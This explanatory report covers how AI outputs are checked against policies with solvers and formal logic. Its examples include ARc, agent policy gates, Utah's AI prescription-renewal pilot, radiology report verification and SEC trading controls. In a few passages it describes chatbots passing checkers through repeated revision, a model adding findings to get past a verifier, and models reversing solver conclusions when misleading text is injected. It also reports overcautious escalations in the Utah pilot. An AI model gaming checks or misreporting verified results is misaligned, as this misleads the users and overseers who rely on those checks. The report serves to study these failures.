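| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Undecided |
| No translations | The policy model has no variables for the text | Undecided |
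| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | Undecided |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Reject |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Pass |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | Undecided |

The service must rule out "impossible" before it considers "valid". If no case satisfies both the policy and the premise, no conclusion has a counterexample, so every conclusion is entailed. Without the earlier test, any claim a chatbot drew from an impossible premise could pass as valid.

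The solver finds the park answer, "not enough", satisfiable because the visitor can afford the visit with credits ($35.3375) but not without them ($35.75). It returns both cases, so the user can see that the answer depends on the credits.

The verdict depends on how the translation interprets "the final expense", which the policy taxes at 10%. The calculation takes it to mean the money the visitor spends, which is $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash. If the tax applied to the whole fee of $38.125 instead and nothing else changed, the visit would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right.

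### How often the verdicts were right

The main test used ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about documents, where many answers hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues produced wrong answers from correct ones by removing a condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran 563 examples three times each, using policy models that no human had vetted. The judges in the table are language models that assess the answer against the document.

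| Checker | Valid statements passed (of 1,131) | False passes (of 558) | Coverage | "Soundness" | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 32.4% | 98.2% | 7.6% |
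| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 55.0% | 97.1% | 7.3% |

As before, soundness counts false passes over all decisions. Requiring three translations to agree cut false passes from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct passes nearly in half. The share of passes that were false therefore fell only slightly, from 7.3% with a single judge to 5.6% in the strictest setting. With just ten false passes in that setting, the difference could be due to chance.

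An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is a reasonable question for an operator, but the last column is more useful to someone who has just received an approved answer.

The last column also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. In this test 67% of the statements were valid. With the same error rates, about 1% of passes would be wrong if 90% of the chatbot's answers were valid, and about 11% if only half were. A pass is therefore least reliable for the least accurate chatbots, which most need checking. The team acknowledges that the mechanically altered answers may differ from the mistakes chatbots really make.

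### Feedback and repeated attempts

Three rounds of revision with the service's feedback raised the share of answers that passed from 9% to 46% on vetted policies from six businesses. Within five rounds, 69% of the satisfiable answers passed, because the solver's two cases showed which condition was missing. Only 25% of the answers with ambiguous translations passed, and none of the impossible ones did. An and colleagues found that ambiguous translations more often needed a change to the policy model, such as removing two variables with overlapping meanings.

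Concrete cases seem to make feedback more useful. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked a language model 65 questions about a dialysis machine and checked its answers with a solver. With no feedback, the solver eventually accepted 55.4% of the answers. The figure rose to 80.0% when the model was told which requirements it had violated, and to 98.5% when it was also given a counterexample.

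These figures show what the checker accepted, and a revised answer can gain acceptance without becoming correct. ConditionalQA includes 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the text. After up to ten revisions, ARc passed an answer to one of them. A panel of three language-model judges passed answers to nine, and three more lenient checkers passed answers to all 14. If a checker occasionally passes wrong answers, a chatbot is more likely to get one through with repeated revisions.

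### How accurate the translations are

To measure a translation directly, researchers need a reference formula to compare it with. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, used FOLIO, a benchmark that pairs English statements with logical formulas. After training for the task, the best of the small models they tested gave a formula equivalent to the reference on the first attempt 44% of the time, up from 16% before training. In 55% of cases, at least one of the trained model's ten attempts was equivalent. Larger models presumably do better, but the results suggest that translating even single statements into logic is hard.

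For training, the team had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, translate each statement ten times and grouped the translations by logical equivalence. When nearly all ten fell into one group, that group was likely to be right, but when they were more evenly split, the correct translation was sometimes in the second-largest group, where a majority vote would have missed it. For such cases the team used a language-model judge or dropped the statement. ARc avoids some of these errors by requiring unanimity, though three models can still misread a statement in the same way.

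### Contradictory, idle and ambiguous rules

A company that formalises its own policy for the first time has no reference formula. A solver can still look for signs of trouble inside the policy model. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for the dialysis machine and then ran four tests:

- whether all the requirements can hold at once
- whether each requirement's trigger can ever occur
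- whether each requirement can be broken at all
- whether the other requirements already imply it

The tests found no contradictions, but they flagged two requirements as redundant. One requires the machine to bypass the dialyser when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity must be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. The translation treated this "must" as a fact, so in the model the conductivity is always within range and the bypass rule never applies.

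This kind of mistake can be dangerous. If someone used a solver to check what the machine must do at 17 mS/cm, the model would contain no such case, so "do nothing" would follow as validly as "bypass the dialyser". Ordinary policies contain many similar sentences. For example, "Customers must file claims within 30 days" can be mistranslated as a statement that all customers do, which would leave the rules on late claims with nothing to apply to.

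Hall and Eiers looked for ambiguous requirements by having the model translate each one five times, with more randomness than usual, and using a solver to compare every pair of its translations. The translations were not all equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements. One requirement sets the limit for detecting air at 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL per minute, and the next sets it at 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400. The translations differed at a flow of exactly 200. The two requirements contradict each other at that flow if both ranges include it, and no limit applies if neither does.

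A language model then rewrote each ambiguous requirement, using the solver's examples, until all five translations agreed. All 12 requirements reached agreement, but this does not show that the new wording kept the original meaning. One requirement has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version mentions only the set rate, and the translations agree at least partly because the other option was removed. Hall and Eiers pass the rewritten text to a human reviewer, who would need to notice that the set volume was missing.

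Checking formulas for consistency is a weak test of whether they have the intended meaning. The researchers also wrote a plausible defective version of each requirement, such as one requiring the opposite of the correct response when the dialysis fluid is too cold. They inserted these one at a time, and all 64 defective sets were still free of contradictions. Comparing each defective formula with the original exposed 63 of the defects, but a company translating its policy for the first time has no original formula to compare against.

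Another test translates each formula into English and then back into logic. For all 64 requirements, the resulting formula was equivalent to the original one. However, a wrong formula can also pass this test. If the initial translation from policy to logic reverses an inequality, the English version will describe the reversed inequality, and the translation back into logic will reproduce it. Someone still has to compare the English with the original policy. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a formula is faithful to its source.

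### Wrong translations that give the right verdict

Suppose the clinic's kidney-test rule is translated backwards, so that a patient's last test must be at least 365 days old instead of at most 365. A renewal for a drug that requires no kidney test passes under both versions, so a reviewer who tried only such drugs would miss the error. It would appear when the check rejected a patient with a recent test or passed one with an old test.

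*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that run without error and return the same verdict as a reference formula but are not equivalent to it. It proves that no score based on the verdict alone can separate these from correct translations. This is almost true by definition, so the practical question is how well other methods can separate them.

The team collected 950 translations that language models had produced for 197 problems. 260 of the translations were wrong even though they led to the right verdict. That proportion reflects how the team built the benchmark and is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The team scored each detection method by the chance that it ranks a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

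| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Translating back into English and again into logic (on a set of 488) | 0.578 |
| A vote among five translations | 0.863 |
| A language model trained for the task | 0.961 |

Voting helps a good deal, which supports ARc's use of several translations. The trained model does better, but its score fell on some unfamiliar styles of logic, to 0.83 on FOLIO and 0.64 on another benchmark. Singh and colleagues also tested the model on disputed translations, for which a panel of language models had voted on what the original text meant. It scored 0.907 at predicting whether a translation was equivalent to the reference formula but only 0.679 at predicting the panel's view. A detector trained to match reference formulas learns the one reading of each text that its formula records.

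### Defects in rules for agents

Policies increasingly govern software agents that make bookings and payments as well as answer questions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. Simple checks then compare each proposed rule with the list of available actions. The table shows the defects found in rules from a customer-service benchmark's airline and retail policies.

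| Defect | Example | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every action and cannot be narrowed | A rule on compensation applies to all actions | 11 | 2 |
| The rule needs a detail that the action lacks | A condition about insurance applies to a change of flight | 8 | 1 |
| The rule demands approval for looking something up | The customer must consent to a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
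| No available action can ever satisfy the condition | The customer must log in, but there is no login | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the action that would satisfy it | Nothing may happen before identification, including identification | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The five readings often produced the same rule, and merging duplicates left only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules, so the counts overstate the number of distinct mistakes. But in a separate run with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked. One of the retail rules would have stopped every conversation. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including a login rule that would have blocked every action the airline's agent could take.

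These defects are easy to find because they concern whether a rule can work at all, but errors of meaning are harder to find. In a telecom policy, the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that banned sending payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations that had ended successfully, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

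The researchers at first missed a subtler error. The airline policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but it lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. The researchers had also written a set of rules by hand as an independent standard, but it contained the same mistake, so comparing the two did not reveal it. Of the 15 blocked cabin changes in a sample, a language-model judge that read the full policy accepted only 3 as permitted. It rejected one because it misread the policy in the same way, and the other 11 on different grounds, such as the price or the payment method.

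The compiler can also miss rules. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Even so, the gate reduced the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, judged against the handwritten rules. For retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. About half of the remaining retail violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

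The airline violation rate without the gate depends heavily on how one ambiguity is resolved. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the handwritten rules require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

### From the solver's result to the reader

Even when the translation is faithful and the solver is right, the result still has to reach the user, and in many systems a language model reports it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a solver's certificate covers only its verdict on a formula, not the sentence the user reads.

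Solver results are also easy to misread. The solver usually receives the negation of the answer, so "unsatisfiable" means that the answer is proved. ARc's verdict "satisfiable" means that the answer might be false, though it sounds like approval.

Huang and Deng gave five openly available language models a solver's verified results for small logic problems and asked them to report the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, the models reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 trials, all involving Llama-3.1-8B. Reversals were far more common when the material the model read contained misleading text, and warnings in the instructions reduced but did not eliminate them. In some cases the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the repeated result would have missed the error.

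When the conclusion can be computed from the verdict, a program can prevent reversals by printing the conclusion itself. To catch every reversal, a monitor would have to compute the correct conclusion anyway and compare it with the model's. A language model can still write the explanation around the conclusion, but nothing certifies that explanation.

### What a proof guarantees

When ARc labels an answer valid, the solver has shown that the conclusion is true in every case that satisfies the policy model and the premise. The service also returns the rules used in the proof, so a third party can check the result with another tool without trusting any language model. The proof assumes that the policy model matches the document, that the premise and conclusion match what the chatbot said, and that the facts in the premise are true. If the visitor to the park is really 60, she does not qualify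 for the senior discount, even if the reasoning about her $35.40 is sound.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a specification of the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model then writes the checkers, along with proofs that each one accepts exactly what its rule in the specification allows. People do not need to review the checkers' code, but they still have to compare the specification with the policy. The proofs do not cover mistakes a language model makes when it extracts the facts of a case from free text.

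Ryanair's rule on delays shows how much a specification leaves to its reader's interpretation. Suppose a passenger takes a flight that leaves six hours late, and a chatbot tells her she can claim a refund. The answer is valid if the policy model allows refunds for every delay of five hours or more, but invalid if it allows them only for passengers who chose not to fly. The solver can prove either result without error, and only the airline or a court can settle which model correctly states the policy.

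## What can be checked in a medical output?

Since January 2026, Utah has had a real counterpart to the imaginary clinic with three renewal rules. Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, may use its AI system to renew prescriptions for Utah residents, and the state has agreed not to enforce the licensing rules that would normally forbid this. In return, the company must follow the conditions in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Utah has since added AI pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

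### The exact conditions

Several of the agreement's conditions translate easily into logic. As before, x stands for the recorded facts, r for the rules and y for the draft renewal.

| Condition | In logic | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is on a list of 192 | drug(y) ∈ List(r) | A schedule to the agreement |
| A licensed provider has already prescribed it | drug(y) = drug(x) | A photo of the label or bottle, then a query to Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records |
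| The treatment stays the same | dose(y) = dose(x) ∧ frequency(y) = frequency(x) | The same |
| The supply lasts 30, 60 or 90 days | days(y) ∈ {30, 60, 90} | The draft |
| The drug is not a controlled substance | ¬controlled(drug(y)) | The legal lists of controlled drugs |
| The prescription belongs to the person asking | name(label) = name(ID) | An outside identity check |

If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

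A programmer still has to make some decisions about even these conditions. The second drug on the list combines acetaminophen, butalbital and caffeine. Butalbital is a barbiturate and a controlled substance, but US federal rules have long exempted some combination products that contain it. A checker that looks up ingredients would reject this drug even though the list permits it, while one that looks up products might pass it.

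The list gives each drug's name, class and one or two uses, but not how patients take it. Doctronic's co-founder has said the company left out all injectables. Medroxyprogesterone, which is on the list for contraception, comes as a tablet and as an injection, so a check of the name alone would accept both forms. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, but it gives no numbers, so someone has to set a limit for each drug.

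A patient cannot override exact conditions by arguing with the system if ordinary code applies them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system. The office added that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

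### Conditions that depend on the patient's answers

The system must also conduct an eight-step medical assessment. The first step confirms the drug, dose, frequency and route. The agreement does not specify how to test the other seven, but the work would probably divide roughly like this:

| Step | What a program could test | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the drug | The patient's condition is one the list gives for it | Whether the patient has that condition |
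| Effectiveness | The patient answered the question | Whether the drug works well enough |
| Side effects | The answer mentions no known serious effect | Whether the drug is causing the patient's tiredness |
| Interactions | No two of the patient's drugs form a known dangerous pair | Whether the patient named every drug and supplement |
| Recent history and lab tests | The latest test is recent enough | Whether a new illness changes the picture |
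| Allergies | The drug matches no reported allergy | Whether the patient knows of them all |
| Symptoms | The answer mentions no symptom on a warning list | Whether the disease is getting worse |

Doctors' objections to the pilot mostly concern the right-hand column. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal may require a doctor to consider how reliably the patient takes the drug and whether treatment goals have changed.

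Utah refused to suspend its pilot of Doctronic, an AI that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the AI must carry out a comprehensive assessment and pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. The mitigation agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not state them. An outsider can check whether a renewed drug was on the list of permitted drugs, but not whether the AI should have passed the case to a physician.

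### What the pilot's figures show

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as lab results, about the rest. A second physician then looked at those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this comes to:

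| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second agrees | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agrees | 22 |
| Escalate | The physician agrees | 193 |
| Escalate | The physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

If the first physician is always right, 9% of the AI's approvals are false passes and its coverage is about 88%. If one favourable opinion out of two is enough, false passes fall to 3% and coverage barely changes. The 3% may be too low, because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned and might have objected to some that the first had approved.

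The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither press account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. More fundamentally, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, both the AI and the physician could approve the renewal without knowing about the drug, and this would count as agreement in the data.

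*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, compares the AI with doctors and reports that reviewers agree with it as often as with each other. This is a fair standard, since doctors often differ about borderline cases, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing information. The slides also mention that the state has removed one drug from the list, which probably explains why Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs.

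Escalations are hard to judge too. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter who asked an AI system to renew a prescription for a normally eligible drug. The system refused and offered a video visit with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently and didn't need more. Without that information, the refusal would look like a false rejection.

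Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation. At three months, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as minor to moderate, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the pilot will track, among other things, whether patients get and take their drugs on time. These are outcome properties, so no check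 on a draft renewal could reveal them.

### What 250 patients can show

Under the agreement, physicians review the decisions for the first 250 patients, counted across all drugs, before any renewal goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Axios, citing Politico, instead reports a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would total 2,250 across the nine classes on the list. The state can amend the protocol in writing, so the threshold may have changed after the parties signed. Under either threshold, the state's letter to the board also requires the system to show consistent safety before the second phase begins.

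Reviewing 250 patients is a reasonable way to measure how often doctors agree with the AI. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of the patients, the review will include 180 renewal recommendations, enough to estimate a 91% agreement rate to within about four percentage points.

The first 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of them received a harmful decision, the 3/n rule from the auditor's example would give 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful decisions is below about 1.2%. If one decision in 1,000 were seriously harmful, the chance of seeing none would be 78% in the first 250 patients and 29% in all 1,250. After those 1,250 patients, a harmful renewal would have at most a one-in-ten chance of being in the monthly sample.

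The figures are even weaker for particular drugs. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, there would be 1.3 per drug, or about 28 per class. Even if none of those 28 cases contained an error, the true error rate for the class could still be 10%. In practice, common drugs would account for most of the cases, and some drugs might not appear at all.

### Dose limits, interactions and ignored alerts

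Hospitals and pharmacies checked doses and drug interactions by computer long before language models existed. The dose check compares the daily dose with a maximum for the patient's weight, and more complete versions also adjust that maximum for age and kidney function. The interaction check looks up every pair of the patient's drugs in a table of dangerous combinations. With n drugs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a patient who takes ten drugs has 45 pairs to check.

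Utah's list shows why the second check is necessary. It includes nitroglycerin, for angina, and sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, which together can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Renewing either drug passes the check that the drug is on the list. A program can easily detect the combination if both drugs are in its input, but not if a patient bought sildenafil online and doesn't mention it.

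Doctors override many of the warnings that these checks raise about their prescriptions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, with 92% appropriate for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function.

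The allergy alerts that doctors dismissed were mostly false rejections, while many of the kidney alerts they dismissed deserved attention. An exact rule can be a poor guide to whether a prescription is acceptable, and people who see many needless warnings may stop reading the useful ones. In an automated renewal system, no doctor is present to override an alert. If every alert blocked a renewal, the system would escalate many patients whose prescriptions are fine. If the designers switched off the noisiest alerts, they would need evidence about which ones doctors are right to ignore.

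### Radiology reports that contradict themselves

A prescription is a short, structured record, but many medical outputs are free text. Vision-language models, which produce text from images, can draft chest X-ray reports. The findings section of a report describes the image, and the impression gives the diagnoses. The two sections sometimes disagree. For example, the findings may describe a blunted costophrenic angle (the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs), which suggests fluid around the lung, while the impression doesn't mention fluid.

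Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, check whether the diagnoses follow from the findings. A language model first turns the findings into true-or-false variables, such as costophrenic_blunting. Another has drafted rules from clinical guidelines, which clinicians then corrected. A rule might be

costophrenic_blunting → pleural_effusion

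where a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. For each possible diagnosis, a solver tests whether the findings and the rules entail it. This produces four classes:

| | The findings entail the diagnosis | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| The impression states it | Supported | Unsupported |
| The impression doesn't state it | Missed | Correctly excluded |

The verifier never returns "undecided". It counts a feature as absent if the findings don't mention it or mention it only vaguely, which follows the usual convention for radiology reports. The rules can also make two diagnoses mutually exclusive. If the findings triggered both, they would contradict the rules, and every diagnosis would count as entailed. ARc screens out such contradictions first, but the procedure Singh and colleagues describe has no such step.

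The team tested seven models. The first three columns of figures compare each impression with the report's own findings. For the last two, a filter deleted the unsupported diagnoses and the team compared the rest with the correct labels for two sets of X-rays, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14.

| Model | Stated diagnoses that the findings entail | Entailed diagnoses that the model states | Reported "soundness" | Change in soundness, in points (CheXpert / NIH) | Change in recall, in points (CheXpert / NIH) |
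|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 53.4% | 35.9% | 95.6% | +3.1 / +3.5 | −9.2 / −5.1 |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.8% | 42.9% | 96.4% | +3.0 / +3.0 | −6.4 / −4.4 |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 24.1% | 97.0% | +4.4 / +4.4 | −3.8 / −5.9 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% | 95.6% | +4.0 / +3.9 | −4.2 / −7.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.6% | 54.3% | 96.5% | +2.0 / +2.5 | −6.0 / −3.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% | 98.1% | +3.0 / +2.8 | −6.0 / −3.3 |
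| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% | 99.4% | +0.6 / +1.3 | −1.1 / −1.0 |

The reported soundness figures fit the measure that An and colleagues used for ARc rather than the paper's own definition. That measure divides the errors by all decisions, including the many diagnoses that the model rightly leaves out, so Llava-Vicuna-7B can have a soundness of 95.6% even though its findings support fewer than half of its diagnoses. The paper defines soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings entail, which would make the soundness column the same as the first column.

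A filter that keeps only entailed diagnoses should bring soundness, as the paper defines it, to exactly 100%, but the reported figures after filtering are between 93.1% and 97.8%. The same reading, that the figures count diagnoses the correct labels contradict, would explain the gap. If so, the filter cut MedGemma-27B's wrong diagnoses on CheXpert from about 70 to 40 per 1,000 decisions and deleted about 12 correct ones. Recall would have fallen six points, from roughly 14% to 8%, which means losing more than a third of the correct diagnoses the model had made. The filter did better on the NIH images, where the share of the same model's diagnoses that were correct rose by 17.8 points.

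Each of the 40 remaining wrong diagnoses follows from the findings in its report. Most are presumably wrong because the findings misdescribe the image, although a faulty rule or label could also be responsible. If a model misses the fluid and writes "costophrenic angles sharp, no effusion", the report is consistent and the verifier accepts it. Singh and colleagues accept this limit and leave the radiologist to compare the findings with the image. That comparison is a large part of a radiologist's job, so the verifier saves less work than the word "guarantee" might suggest. If a model could revise its report after a rejection, it could also pass the check by adding a finding to match the diagnosis.

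The translation into variables seems to be a smaller problem. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

Clinical trials publish long lists of eligibility criteria, and patients' records rarely cover all of them. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible and states what it assumed. Language models translate the criteria and the record into logic, and solvers make the decision.

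Suppose a trial requires that

age ≥ 18 ∧ stage = IV ∧ kidneyFunction ≥ 45 ∧ ¬takesAnticoagulant

A 62-year-old patient has stage III cancer. Her record doesn't mention anticoagulants or give a result for kidney function. The clinic's policy is to treat an unmentioned drug as not taken, but it has no policy on missing lab results. VERDICT marks her age and cancer stage as observed, the absence of anticoagulants as imputed (filled in by policy), and her kidney function as unresolved.

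| Part of the answer | For this patient |
|---|---|
| Decision | Ineligible |
| Trace (the steps that led to the decision) | The trial requires stage IV and the record gives stage III |
| Assumptions | Kidney function would be at least 45 |
| Conditions that would reverse the decision | The cancer reaches stage IV |

A solver finds the conditions that would reverse the decision by keeping as many of the patient's recorded facts as it can while satisfying the trial's criteria. The facts it must drop are those conditions.

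If her cancer does reach stage IV, VERDICT will classify her as eligible even though nobody has measured her kidney function. The solver only has to find a possible value for the missing result that satisfies the criteria. ARc would label this answer "satisfiable" and not pass it, because the record doesn't entail it. VERDICT's looser standard suits trial screening, where staff can test her kidneys before she enrols, but for a prescription renewal it would mean assuming that the result of an overdue test was acceptable.

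The evaluation compared VERDICT with language models that decide eligibility directly. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The first benchmark has 552 pairs of patients and trials, most of them labeled by a panel of language-model judges. The second has 363 pairs with official human judgments.

| Benchmark | Underlying model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
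|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR 2016 | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR 2016 | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR 2016 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC 2021 | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC 2021 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC 2021 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT's lead was small with the strongest model on the first benchmark and larger elsewhere. Using a solver doesn't by itself explain the lead, because another solver-based system scored only 0.700, 0.700 and 0.470 on the second benchmark. The researchers attribute it to the way VERDICT separately translates the criteria, searches for evidence and handles missing facts.

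VERDICT and the language models differed more in consistency. Even when the researchers applied the policy on missing information to each criterion in advance, the language models' final decisions matched the one the policy required in only 71–81% of cases. The researchers also took patients the models had rejected and edited their records to remove the stated reasons. The models changed their decision in 27–65% of these cases, so the stated reasons often weren't the ones that mattered. Some failures may be due to bad edits, since a clinician found only about 80% of a sample valid. VERDICT changes its decision in 100% of such cases, but this is a theorem about its formal version of each case. It may not hold for the actual record if there is a mistake in the translation.

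A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons and judged five to be ties. This is one person's opinion. The patient records in both benchmarks were also synthetic, so they were probably tidier than real ones.

With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments in 59 of the 363 cases. The researchers traced each disagreement to its cause:

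- 31 came from filling in missing information differently from the benchmark
- 14 came from official judgments that were looser than strict eligibility
- 10 came from mistakes in translating the text
- 3 came from criteria that no patient record could settle
- 1 came from a trial description with a section missing

Better translation could therefore fix only about a sixth of the disagreements. More than half depended on what to assume when information is missing from the record, which the benchmark did not specify. A hospital that uses such a system can write its own policy for these cases, and the solver will apply it to every patient in the same way. But if the policy treats every unmentioned drug as not taken, the system will be wrong about every patient whose doctor forgot to record a drug they take.

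## What can be checked in a lending or trading decision?

US law already requires automated checks on securities orders before they take effect. Funds and trading firms often reach an exchange through a broker's connection, and some of their orders used to bypass the broker's own systems. A faulty program could run up losses that the broker would have to cover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and gave its reasons in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

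### The checks on an order

Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject an order whose price or size is out of bounds, or that looks like a duplicate
- block an order that breaks any legal requirement that applies before entry
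- block an order for a security that the person may not trade
- restrict access to approved people and accounts
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade

The first four are admissibility conditions. For an order y to buy a security s for customer c, a broker might write the credit limit and the price bound as

exposure(c) + price(y) × quantity(y) ≤ limit(c)

|price(y) − lastPrice(s)| ≤ 0.05 × lastPrice(s)

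Suppose the customer has a limit of $5 million and has already used $4.9 million of it. An order for 3,000 shares at $40 would add $120,000, so the checker rejects it. If the last trade was at $40, the second condition accepts prices from $38 to $42, so it rejects the order if the trader types 400 instead of 40.

The rule requires "appropriate" limits but lets the broker set the numbers. The first formula would be just as exact with a limit of $5 billion, but it would hardly ever reject anything. The broker must therefore review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

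The credit check also depends on the customer's other orders, so the checker must keep a running total. The SEC wants that total to include orders as soon as they enter the market, because a fast program can send thousands before anyone adds up the completed trades.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one, which still held a function the firm had stopped using years before. The new orders carried a flag that switched this function on. An earlier change to the software had disconnected the function from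 the counter that tracked filled shares, so it kept sending orders after a customer's order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight checked orders for errors, but mostly before they reached the router. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders going in. It would have caught the fault almost at once if it had checked that it never sent more shares for a customer than the customer had ordered.

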